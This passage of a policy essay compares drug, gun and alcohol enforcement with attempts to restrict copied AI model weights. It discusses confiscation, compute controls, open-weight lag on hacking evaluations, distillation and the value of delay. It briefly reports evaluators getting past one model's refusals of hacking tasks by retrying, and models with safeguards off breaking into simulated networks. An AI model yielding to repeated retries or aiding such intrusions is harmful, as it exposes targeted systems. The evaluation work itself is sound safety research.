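Some people clearly bought a gun to kill themselves, so the purchase was a result of their suicide risk as well as a cause of it. They presumably already intended to kill themselves during the ten-day wait, when only one buyer died by firearm. Nine died on the first day they could collect the gun, and 102 in the week after that. The figures can't show how many lives the wait saved, because every buyer in California has to wait.

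Intention at the time of purchase is a less plausible explanation for deaths years later. To test for other hidden differences, Studdert and colleagues calculated an E-value, the strength that an unmeasured trait would need to explain away the whole association. For a risk ratio R, it is

R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For the overall suicide ratio of 3.67, the formula gives 6.8, so the trait would have to make suicide nearly seven times as likely and be nearly seven times as common among owners. For the ratios in the table, it gives about 10 for the second and third years but only 2.5 for years four to six. The case that owning the gun caused the deaths is therefore strongest in the second and third years. Those deaths came too late for most of them to involve guns bought for suicide, and the gap between owners and non-owners is still hard to explain in other ways.

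### Prohibition: measuring an illegal market

From 1920 to 1933, the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Federal agents enforced the ban to some degree throughout, so comparing those years with earlier ones measures the combined effect of the rule and its enforcement. Even this combined effect is hard to measure, because bootleggers did not report their sales.

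In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime that tend to rise and fall with drinking, such as deaths from cirrhosis of the liver and arrests for drunkenness. They measured how these statistics related to recorded sales in years when alcohol was legal, then used that relationship to estimate consumption during the ban. They concluded that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years.

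The method assumes that the ban did not change how these measures relate to drinking. But arrests for drunkenness depend on how actively the police pursue it as well as on how many people are drunk, and a ban may well change both. Badly made liquor can kill people who drink no more than before. Cirrhosis takes years of drinking to develop, but a damaged liver partly recovers once drinking stops. Cirrhosis deaths can therefore fall quickly when people drink less and rise only slowly when they start again, which would make a short ban look more successful than it was.

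Estimates of the ban's effect also depend on what would have happened without it. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) allowed for other influences on drinking and found a much less favourable result. The ban had only a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared states and found that state prohibitions had very little effect on cirrhosis deaths, while the constitutional ban reduced them by about 10–20%. Cirrhosis had already been declining before 1920, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the ban's effect. Miron worked on all three papers, and his estimates still range from a large initial reduction to a possible increase. They differ because the methods differ, and there are no sales records that could settle the disagreement.

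Miron offers three explanations for a small effect. Drinkers may not have cared much about price. The ban may have made alcohol more attractive as forbidden fruit. Or prices may not have risen much, because bootleggers saved money by evading taxes and regulations. Existing data give some support to the third explanation, but Miron notes that figures for both price and quantity are missing for the period, so the ban's effects on supply and demand can't be estimated separately.

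### Enforcement with little or no change in the law

In July 2001, police in the London borough of Lambeth stopped arresting people for having small amounts of cannabis. Officers still confiscated the drug and recorded an offence, but gave a warning. Possession remained illegal and the penalties for dealing did not change, so the change was almost entirely in enforcement. *Crime and the Depenalization of Cannabis Possession* (Adda, McConnell and Rasul, 2014) compared Lambeth with the rest of London using monthly police records from 1998 to 2006.

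Recorded cannabis offences rose by 29.3% more in Lambeth than elsewhere during the 13-month scheme, and the relative increase was 61.0% in the years after it. Other crime, such as burglary and robbery, eventually fell by 9.4% relative to the rest of London, and the police solved more of it. Adda and colleagues attribute this to officers having more time for such crime. Residents may still have been worse off on balance. House prices fell by 5%, with the losses concentrated around the places where dealers were most active, according to *The effects of depenalizing cannabis*, a summary by the paper's publisher, IZA.

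Recorded offences can rise without a rise in cannabis use, because an officer who can issue a warning instead of making an arrest may record offences that he would once have ignored. Adda and colleagues expect that some of this happened, but they doubt that it explains the whole increase, because offences rose sharply only after six months, when the police announced that they would extend the scheme. The timing supports their view but does not prove it, since officers as well as cannabis users could have taken the extension as a sign that the new approach was permanent.

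The figures for hard drugs have the same ambiguity. IZA describes a 12% rise in Lambeth as higher demand, whereas Adda and colleagues see evidence that the police put more effort into catching suppliers. When the police produce the statistics, a change in policing affects both the recorded figures and the activity they are meant to measure.

Two other features of Lambeth limit how far the study's results apply elsewhere. Policing there never went back to what it had been. After July 2002 officers could still give warnings, and they made arrests mainly in aggravated cases, such as smoking openly in public, so the later figures describe a stricter version of the scheme rather than what happened after it ended. Buyers could also travel to Lambeth from other boroughs, which concentrated the trade there. Adda and colleagues used a mathematical model of the market to estimate the effects of relaxing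 enforcement across all of London. In the model, buyers would stop travelling to Lambeth, and the city could keep many of the benefits while avoiding some of the harm.

California provides a rare randomised trial of stricter enforcement. The state compares its records of gun sales with lists of people who have since lost the right to own a gun, for example through a conviction or a restraining order, and sends teams to recover the weapons. The programme could not expand everywhere at once, so researchers had the state randomise the order in which cities got the teams. *Population-level effects on crime of recovering firearms from armed prohibited persons* (Wintemute, Tancredi and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 363 cities under the same law, 187 of which got the teams early and 176 later.

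After adjustment, the early cities showed no statistically significant difference in gun homicides, robberies or assaults. Gun assaults were an estimated 29% higher in the early cities, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% lower to 68% higher. The teams are unlikely to have caused an increase that large. In the Los Angeles and San Francisco Bay areas, gun assaults in the two groups had begun to diverge a year before the trial, which can happen by chance even when groups are randomised.

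The null result is also much less informative than you would expect from a trial of 363 cities. Only about 70 people in every 100,000 were eligible for a visit, and the teams reached about a quarter of them. If eligible people were ten times as likely as other residents to commit a gun assault, they would commit about 0.7% of all gun assaults. Even if each visit prevented all further assaults by that person, the programme would reduce the total by less than 0.2%, which is far too small a change to detect with an interval this wide.

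The study period was also short, less than three months in one region, and only 69% of the cities in the deferred group waited as planned. A longer trial would still have missed people who acquired their guns illegally, because the state identifies barred owners through sales records. Wintemute and colleagues think such people may be the majority of barred owners in California. They were also working on an individual-level analysis, which should better test whether losing a gun changes what its owner does.

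Comparing individuals without random assignment can also mislead, because the groups may already differ. *Firearms and the incidence of arrest* reports that, among people under domestic violence restraining orders, those whose guns the authorities recovered had fewer earlier arrest charges than other gun owners in the study. The recovery effort may mainly have picked out people who were willing to comply and already less dangerous.

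The trial does cast doubt on an earlier modelling study, which estimated that the programme prevented more than 100 gun homicides a year from 2007 to 2016. For much of that time the programme was a pilot with fewer than 2,000 investigations a year, so it would have had to prevent more than one homicide for every 20 investigations. Wintemute and colleagues do not find this believable.

Inconclusive results are normal in research on gun laws. *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review maintained by the American research institute RAND, rates the evidence on how various gun laws affect outcomes such as suicide and homicide. It counts only studies whose design could plausibly separate cause from coincidence. For most combinations of a law and an outcome, the reviewers have found either no such study or evidence they rate inconclusive, typically because good studies disagree or the only one has an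 uncertain result. An exception is the strong evidence that laws requiring owners to keep guns away from children reduce firearm suicides among the young. As in the California trial, a law whose evidence is rated inconclusive may still have an effect, but one too small or too narrowly targeted to show up in a state's or city's crime figures.

### When enforcement removes most of the supply

In Lambeth and California, the authorities dealt with people who had the banned good. A 1995 campaign against the American methamphetamine trade targeted the ingredients instead. A new federal law had tightened control of ephedrine, a medicine that illegal laboratories used to make the drug, and had let the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. That May, the DEA shut down two suppliers that seem to have provided more than half of the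 ingredients used nationwide. Because the law made this enforcement possible, the effects of the two are not entirely separate.

In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

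An interrupted time series around a single event is usually weak evidence, but this one is fairly convincing because the changes were large and sudden, came just after a known loss of supply, and then reversed. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce the whole pattern. However, we can't predict from a single event how well the next such operation would work.

American states later restricted sales of cold medicines containing similar ingredients, and because they did so at different times, researchers could compare them. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that these laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no sign that people consumed less of the drug. Foreign supply is a likely reason. According to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, domestic production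 fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, and Mexico became the main supplier. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 while purity rose from 56% to 92%. An official who judged progress by laboratory closures would have missed that the drug was becoming cheaper and stronger.

### The average effect of a ban and the marginal effect of more enforcement

Such results are weak evidence that drug bans don't work, because most of these studies measure what happens when a government enforces an existing ban more or less strictly, rather than what would happen if it had no ban.

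The average effect of enforcing a ban is the harm it prevents compared with open supply, divided by the amount of enforcement. The marginal effect is the harm that one more unit of enforcement would prevent. Suppose a ban with 1,000 officers prevents 500 harms a year compared with open supply, an average of 0.5 per officer. If another 100 officers would prevent only five more harms a year, the marginal effect is 0.05 per officer. A minister who relied on the average would expect the new officers to prevent 50. A critic who looked only at the marginal effect might wrongly conclude that the ban was nearly useless, when it already prevents 500 harms a year.

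Pollack and Reuter's review, *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014), concluded that illegality raises drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but found little evidence that more arrests, longer sentences or more seizures raise them further. They warned that the studies were few and had serious weaknesses. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* similarly concludes that the available evidence does not suggest that arresting dealers or seizing drugs has a lasting effect on supply. It mentions some real shortages, such as that of heroin in Australia in 2000, but these were temporary, and nobody is sure why they happened when similar efforts elsewhere failed.

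A plausible reason for the pattern is that sellers in an illegal trade face most of the same difficulties whether the police are moderately or very active. Once the police make some effort against the trade, sellers have to hide, work in small groups, avoid advertising and manage without courts or banks. Extra enforcement mainly raises the payment that dealers want for the risk of prison. For example, a dealer might sell 1,000 doses a year at $50 each, when a legal dose would cost $2. He has a 10% chance of going to prison and would accept that risk for $5,000, or $5 a dose. If the police raise the chance to 12%, he needs another $1 a dose. Illegality had already added $48 to the price, and the 20% increase in the risk of prison raises it by another 2%.

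*The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) argues that even when enforcement raises prices, the result may not be worth the cost. The argument depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% price rise reduces consumption by about 5%, so total spending on the drug rises by about 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). In a competitive illegal market, the extra money covers the costs of smuggling, hiding and going to prison rather than becoming profit, and those costs are a waste from society's point of view.

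More exactly, if the price is P and the elasticity is ε, then selling one unit more changes total spending by

P × (1 − 1/ε).

With a price of $100 and an elasticity of 0.5, this comes to −$100, so preventing one sale raises total spending on the drug by $100. Preventing it benefits society only if the harm from that unit would have exceeded the user's gain by more than $100. The cost of police and prisons raises that threshold further. If the elasticity is 2, the formula gives +$50, so total spending falls by $50 for each sale prevented, and the case for enforcement is much easier to make.

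Becker and colleagues argue that a tax on a legal drug could reduce consumption by as much as a ban or more, at a lower cost, because the government receives the money that traffickers would otherwise spend on evasion. Some sellers would go underground to avoid the tax, so it would need enforcement too. The argument leaves room for bans on goods that do enormous harm per unit, but it means that a higher price is not in itself evidence of success, even though price is often the first thing researchers can measure.

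### Countable objects, local markets and visible seizures

These studies depend on being able to count purchases, ownership or use. Researchers could use California's registers to identify who bought a first handgun and on what day, and which barred owners still had one. The registers have gaps, such as handguns bought before 1996 and any gun acquired illegally, but they cover enough purchases for a study of 26 million people. No comparable records exist for alcohol under Prohibition, and estimates disagree on whether the ban reduced drinking.

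Most of the comparisons also depend on markets being at least partly local. The rest of London could serve as a comparison for Lambeth because people had to travel to Lambeth to buy cannabis there, although enough people did so to complicate the results. Similarly, recovering guns in one Californian city leaves most of the guns in the next city in place.

Seizures also have to be observable and leave people without what was seized. A recovery team can list the guns it took, and their former owner has to find others. When the DEA closed the two suppliers, researchers knew the date and the suppliers' rough share of the market, and they could use the street price to see the shortage and when it ended. The provider of a hosted AI model can count accounts and record the day it closed each one. Model weights that people can download for free from anywhere have no register of copies and no price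 to track, and seizing one copy leaves all the others in use.

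## How copying changes possession and limits confiscation

If the police confiscate a laptop with a model's weights on it, the laptop's owner can download the weights again that evening, as long as somebody still offers them. Enforcement against copied software therefore works differently from enforcement against guns or drugs.

### How a file differs from a gun

Someone who passes on a copy of a model's weights keeps the original, unlike someone who gives away a gun, so every holder could supply everybody else. Closing two suppliers was enough to cause the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, but no single supplier of a widely copied file is that important.

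Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, however much the model cost to train. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI persuasion, said that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, probably cost millions of dollars. It added that a thief could copy stolen weights across the internet, which nobody can do with stolen centrifuges, uranium ore or drugs.

A developer that publishes weights also can't take them back. As *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains, publication permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The safeguards that remain are weak. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

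Finally, an outsider can't count the copies of a model's weights. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment plants and detectable materials. Copying weights leaves no such traces. A website's download counter doesn't reliably show how many copies exist, because one person may download a model five times and another may download it once and pass it to fifty others. If police seize 500 copies, they can't tell whether that is half of the total or a thousandth.

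### What a seizure achieves

Suppose the police seize 99% of 1,000 illegal guns. Ten are left until people make or buy new ones. If smugglers bring in 20 a month, it takes more than four years to get back to 1,000.

Now suppose the police seize 99% of 1,000 copies of a model, and that the number of copies doubles every week. Ten are left, which become 20 after one week and 640 after six. They reach 1,000 again in about 6.6 weeks. In general, if the police seize a share s of the copies and the rest double every D weeks, recovery takes

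D × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) weeks.

| Share seized | Copies left out of 1,000 | Weeks until there are 1,000 again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10.0 |

If the number of copies doubles weekly, missing only a tenth as many copies means the number takes just 3.3 weeks longer to recover. The police could also seize copies continuously, but they would have to seize half of them every week just to stop the number from growing.

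Weekly doubling is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. If a public website still offers the weights, people who lost their copies can replace them at once. But a spy agency that has stolen a model may want to be the only outsider with it, so the number of copies might not grow at all.

Confiscation could work soon after a leak, while there are few copies. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, their chance of finding every copy is 97% when there are three, 37% when there are 100, and about 0.004% when there are 1,000. Even when they find every copy, they may not know it, because they don't know how many there were.

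When a model is widely available, the number of copies seized is a poor measure of how many people have access. Enforcement can still have an effect by deterring people or making the model harder to find, as film and music companies hoped when they took action against file-sharing. These effects depend on how people respond to enforcement, which can't be determined from a list of seized laptops.

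### Hosted access and hardware

A provider can end access to a model it hosts, which nobody can do once users have their own copies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for every customer because it was hard to comply more narrowly, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. If those customers had held the weights, carrying out the order would have depended on each of them deleting their copy.

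People who have the weights still need a computer that can run them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), according to the investor Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes. The file would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but holding it in memory would take 18 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore counts access to such a model from when a person has both the weights and whatever else is needed to use them.

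Most people would rent the hardware, which is cheap. AISI tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But renters rely on another company, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse. This can apply to a cloud company that runs someone else's open-weight model.

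This control does not work for smaller models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free tools that run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. Controlling hardware is therefore useful only while the dangerous capability requires a large model, and a capability that needs a data centre one year may run on a desktop computer a few years later.

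In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) regard computing hardware as the main place to intervene, and warn that it becomes very hard to prevent the use of model weights once they have spread. They tentatively judge that limiting access to vetted users and restricting open releases face no technical hurdles. They say that models that run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy much less useful, don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

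### Falling costs and the burden of enforcement

Even if nobody copies a model, other developers can develop similar capabilities themselves, and doing so gets cheaper over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, analyses how this affects a government's attempt to keep a capability from people it distrusts.

In Sytsma's framework, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. Enforcement then has to close a growing gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number the government will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if the government never relaxes them.

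This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than a real forecast. Acquiring a hacking capability costs $100 million at first, and the cost falls tenfold each year. Ten actors value the capability at $100 million or more, 100 at $10 million or more, and 1,000 at $1 million or more. The government tolerates five actors having it and spends $1 million a year to stop each of the others.

| Year | Cost of acquiring it | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop | Yearly cost of enforcement |
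|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 5 | $5 million |
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | 95 | $95 million |
| 2 | $1 million | 1,000 | 995 | $995 million |

If the government can spend at most $200 million a year, enforcement becomes unaffordable after about 16 months.

An export control that doubles the cost of acquisition postpones that point by only 3.6 months, because a cost that falls tenfold each year halves in that time. If the control raises the price from $100 million to $200 million, it deters an actor who values the capability at $150 million. It does not affect an actor who values it at $1 billion, or one who could not afford even the original price. Sytsma similarly concludes that such controls mainly affect actors close to the margin, and that they contain the capability for a limited period rather than permanently.

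The government could also enforce the rule by monitoring the few companies that rent out powerful computers. Suppose this costs a fixed $50 million a year, plus only $100,000 for each actor that must be stopped. Enforcement would be ten times as expensive at the start, but the budget would last about 26 months instead of 16. This fits Sytsma's advice to invest in methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

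Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The regime in the example also fails for three reasons. Costs keep falling, more actors want the capability than the government tolerates, and stopping the rest costs more than the government can spend. These reasons may not match the formal conditions in the RAND model. The government has little control over the general progress that makes AI cheaper, but it can choose how many actors to tolerate and how to stop the others.

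Publishing the weights lowers the cost all at once. If $100,000 of hardware were then enough, and the pattern in the table continued, 10,000 actors would find the capability worth having on the day of release. Stopping them would cost about $10 billion a year by the first method and about $1 billion by the second, and either amount would exceed the government's budget.

For the longer term, Sytsma proposes controlling the other things a person needs to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have spread. This seems more promising for biology, where an attacker needs materials and laboratory equipment that can't be downloaded. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a vulnerable target, so the equivalent for hacking is mostly to reduce the number of vulnerable targets.

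### How long until open-weight models catch up

The lag of open-weight models is the time from a closed model's release to that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. The gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

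For hacking, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

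Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model at that point, GLM-5.3, matched the scores that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this figure doesn't show that the gap has grown since AISI's measurement.

The tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Private tests may instead understate these models' abilities, because companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly. The lag could plausibly be anywhere from four months to most of a year, depending on the skill.

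Policy decisions depend on how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, and past lags are an uncertain guide to that. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jump it saw in closed models in April 2026. Closed models have improved again since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027.

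### Other ways to get the capability

A determined actor can use distillation instead of waiting for someone to publish a model's weights. Distillation means training a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher" model. Just Security, a legal and policy website, calls it a well-established and often legitimate technique, and companies use it to make small versions of their own models.

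The dispute concerns distillation without the provider's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, relays Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distill it. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Companies spend heavily on protecting their weights from theft, but distillation bypasses this protection because the other developer needs only the model's answers.

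It is unclear how much these developers gained. As CNAS explains, measuring this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost. Distillation could explain why Chinese models are relatively strong in science and programming, but so could a decision by developers to concentrate on these useful skills. CNAS considers the evidence strong enough to act on, partly because firms in a competitive market wouldn't make such an effort for nothing. That is a reasonable basis for inferring that distillation helps, but not for estimating how many months it saves.

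Theft of a model's weights is, as far as anyone knows, rarer than distillation. But a stolen copy has all of the original model's abilities, whereas a distilled model may acquire only some of them.

Commey's model shows why blocking one route may achieve little. Each route has a constant annual rate, and the rates add up. For sophisticated attackers, the model assumes a total rate of 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. As an invented example, suppose 0.50 of that comes from a competitor's release, 0.30 from distillation and 0.15 from theft. Perfect security against theft would reduce the total to 0.80 and lengthen the average wait to 1.25 years, a gain of less than two and a half months. The rates are assumed, not measured, and can be added only if the routes are independent.

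### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a hacking model would cause two serious incidents a month if everyone could use it, and that a restriction delays its spread by four months. It isn't watertight, and a quarter of the incidents happen anyway. The restriction then postpones

2 × 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 6 incidents.

Whether a restriction prevents attacks or only delays them depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by three months, and they then work through 48 vulnerable systems one by one. If nobody repairs any of the systems, the attackers still eventually reach all 48 and just finish three months later. Delaying an attack has some value, but the total number of attacks is the same.

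Now suppose that defenders repair four systems a month. Without the restriction, attackers hit another two a month, so after eight months all 48 have been either attacked or repaired, 16 of them attacked. With the restriction, attackers hit two systems and defenders repair 16 in the first four months. The remaining 30 take another five months, in which attackers hit ten. Attacks total 12 instead of 16, so the restriction prevents four of the six postponed incidents.

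In general, if attackers hit *a* systems per month and defenders repair *d*, the share of postponed incidents that never happen is *d* / (*a* + *d*). A restriction is worth more when defenders work quickly, and in this example it is worth nothing if they make no repairs during the delay.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Many of the defences she has in mind don't involve AI, so a government can use the time even if the restricted model doesn't help defenders.

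Vetted access is an attempt to speed up the repairs by giving defenders the model first. Commey points out that this gives a defender a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the model's general release. With a deployment rate of μ a year, an attackers' rate of λ and a head start of τ years, the probability is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

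If a defender takes six months on average (μ = 2 per year), attackers find substitutes at Commey's rate of 0.95 per year, and the head start is four months, the defender has a 42% chance of finishing in time. Even with no time limit, the chance would be only 68%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

A repair also protects users only once it reaches them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so it can help attackers more than users until users receive it.

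The number of flaws that defenders disclose is therefore a poor measure of how well they use the time. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to them. He thinks this looks like the system working, but it could equally mean that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed. Counting the systems that are still vulnerable would settle the question.

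### Does copying make restriction futile?

Many people conclude from the ease of copying that restrictions on AI models are pointless. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some developer will build and publish an equally capable model.
2. Everyone can then copy it, and nobody can recall the copies.
3. The people whom the restriction was meant to stop will be among those who get one.
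4. A restriction that people eventually get round prevents no harm.

The claim that someone will publish an equal model has a good record so far. Gomes cites R1, a strong open-weight model that DeepSeek produced in January 2025 despite American limits on chip exports. A paper from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, adds that outsiders find it unusually hard to verify what AI developers are doing, so even an agreement to stop would be hard to enforce. But the claim doesn't include a date, and a few months can matter. It also depends on developers continuing to publish their best work. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI's list of models shows that it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service.

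Confiscating a published model is close to hopeless because nobody can recall the copies. This problem doesn't apply to a model that nobody outside the company has. If anything, it is a reason for more care before publication, because a company that withholds the weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publication.

Some targets of a restriction are more likely than others to get a copy anyway. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can get a substitute by theft, distillation or purchase, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is freely available. With Commey's rates, 61% of sophisticated attackers would have a substitute within a year even if the developer withheld the model, so publication would add access for only the other 39%, but for nearly all opportunistic attackers. A restriction is therefore much better at delaying opportunistic attackers than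 sophisticated ones. At the same rates, withholding a model can also delay scattered defenders longer than sophisticated attackers, with average waits of 1.43 and 1.05 years respectively.

The last premise is the weakest, because a temporary restriction prevents harm if defenders use the time, as in the example of the 48 systems. This reply fails if defenders have nothing useful to do, or if they would begin repairs only once the model had spread.

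Gomes goes further and argues that restriction can make matters worse by driving people to tools that nobody monitors. One piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had forbidden. The survey shows that people get round workplace rules, but it is weak evidence about criminals and doesn't measure whether the forbidden tools led to more harm than permitted ones would have.

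The argument succeeds against attempts to remove a published model from circulation, but it shows only that the benefit of withholding a model in the first place is temporary.

### Why control groups fail

Cannabis buyers travelled to Lambeth, which made it harder to compare the borough with the rest of London. Users of open-weight models don't have to travel, because a model released in one country is available in every other country within hours.

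Suppose that country A forbids its developers to publish hacking models and country B doesn't. A developer in B then publishes one.

| | Attacks per month before | Attacks per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (publication forbidden) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Country B (publication allowed) | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The difference between the changes is zero, so the estimated effect of A's law is also zero. The true effect depends on what A's developers would have done without the law. If they would have published an even better model, causing another 20 attacks a month in each country, the law prevented 40 attacks a month. The estimate leaves out this benefit because both countries received it equally. If the developers had never intended to publish anything, the law prevented no attacks, and the table would look the same.

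Comparing the same country over time avoids this problem, but new models come out so quickly that their effects are hard to separate. Francis (2026) notes that Kimi K3 came out just a week after Anthropic's Fable model returned from its suspension. Any change in attacks that summer could be due to either model.

Researchers could instead compare kinds of attack. If a new model is good at breaking into web browsers but no better than older models at guessing passwords, password attacks can serve as the comparison. This fails if attackers switch from one kind to the other, and they have an obvious reason to switch when one becomes easier.

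Trials with volunteers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Take the earlier example of an uplift of three percentage points, from 2% to 5%. If half of the control group secretly uses an equally good open-weight model, 3.5% of that group succeed, and the measured uplift falls to 1.5 points. The lower figure may still be the right one for a policy decision if people outside the trial would find the same substitute as often. To check this, researchers have to record what the control group used.

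Hosted access allows comparisons between countries or customers because a provider decides which accounts can use a model, but these comparisons stay clean only until an open-weight equivalent appears. If that takes four months and an unrestricted group has two incidents a month, the group would have eight incidents in that time. A similar group under a restriction that stopped three-quarters of incidents would have two. If the restriction had no effect, chance alone would split ten incidents at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. A study of this size could therefore easily fail to detect even a very effective restriction.

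## What enforcement against copied files and online services has achieved

Songs and films spread in much the same way as model weights. Governments have tried for more than twenty years to stop people sharing them, and economists have measured some of the results. They could often use other countries as a comparison group, because each law applied in only one country while the files were available everywhere. A Swedish law, for example, could deter people in Sweden from sharing files without reducing what was available to people in Norway.

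### A Swedish law that courts hardly used

On 1 April 2009, Sweden began to apply IPRED, a European directive on enforcing copyright. Sharing copyrighted files was already illegal, but the new law let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider identify the person behind an internet address. Courts would order this only for people who had uploaded protected material or downloaded a lot of it. But people who download a file with BitTorrent, then the most popular file-sharing system, also upload pieces of it, so most file sharers could be identified under the law.

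Adermon and Liang (2010), in *Piracy, Music and Movies*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which made no such change that year. They measured internet traffic at the exchange points where providers' networks meet. Swedish traffic fell by 40% on the day the law took effect. The table shows their difference-in-differences estimates for the rest of the year.

| Months of 2009 | Internet traffic | Sales of physical music | Sales of digital music |
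|---|---|---|---|
| April–June | −22.5% | +31.2% | +22.5% |
| July–September | −14.3% | +22.7% | +83.3% |
| October–December | −1.5% | +9.0% | +99.9% |

The first figure for digital music and the last ones for traffic and physical music could easily be due to chance.

Piracy must have fallen by a larger percentage than total traffic, because the law gave nobody a reason to cut down on lawful use. Adermon and Liang assumed that half of Swedish traffic was piracy, based on an estimate that file sharing made up 53% of traffic in Germany. On that assumption, the average fall in traffic of 18.4% over the first six months implies a 36.8% fall in piracy. If piracy had made up four-fifths of traffic, it would imply a fall of only 23%. The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), has slightly different estimates for those six months, with traffic down 16% and music sales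 up 36%, and concludes that the effects almost disappeared afterwards.

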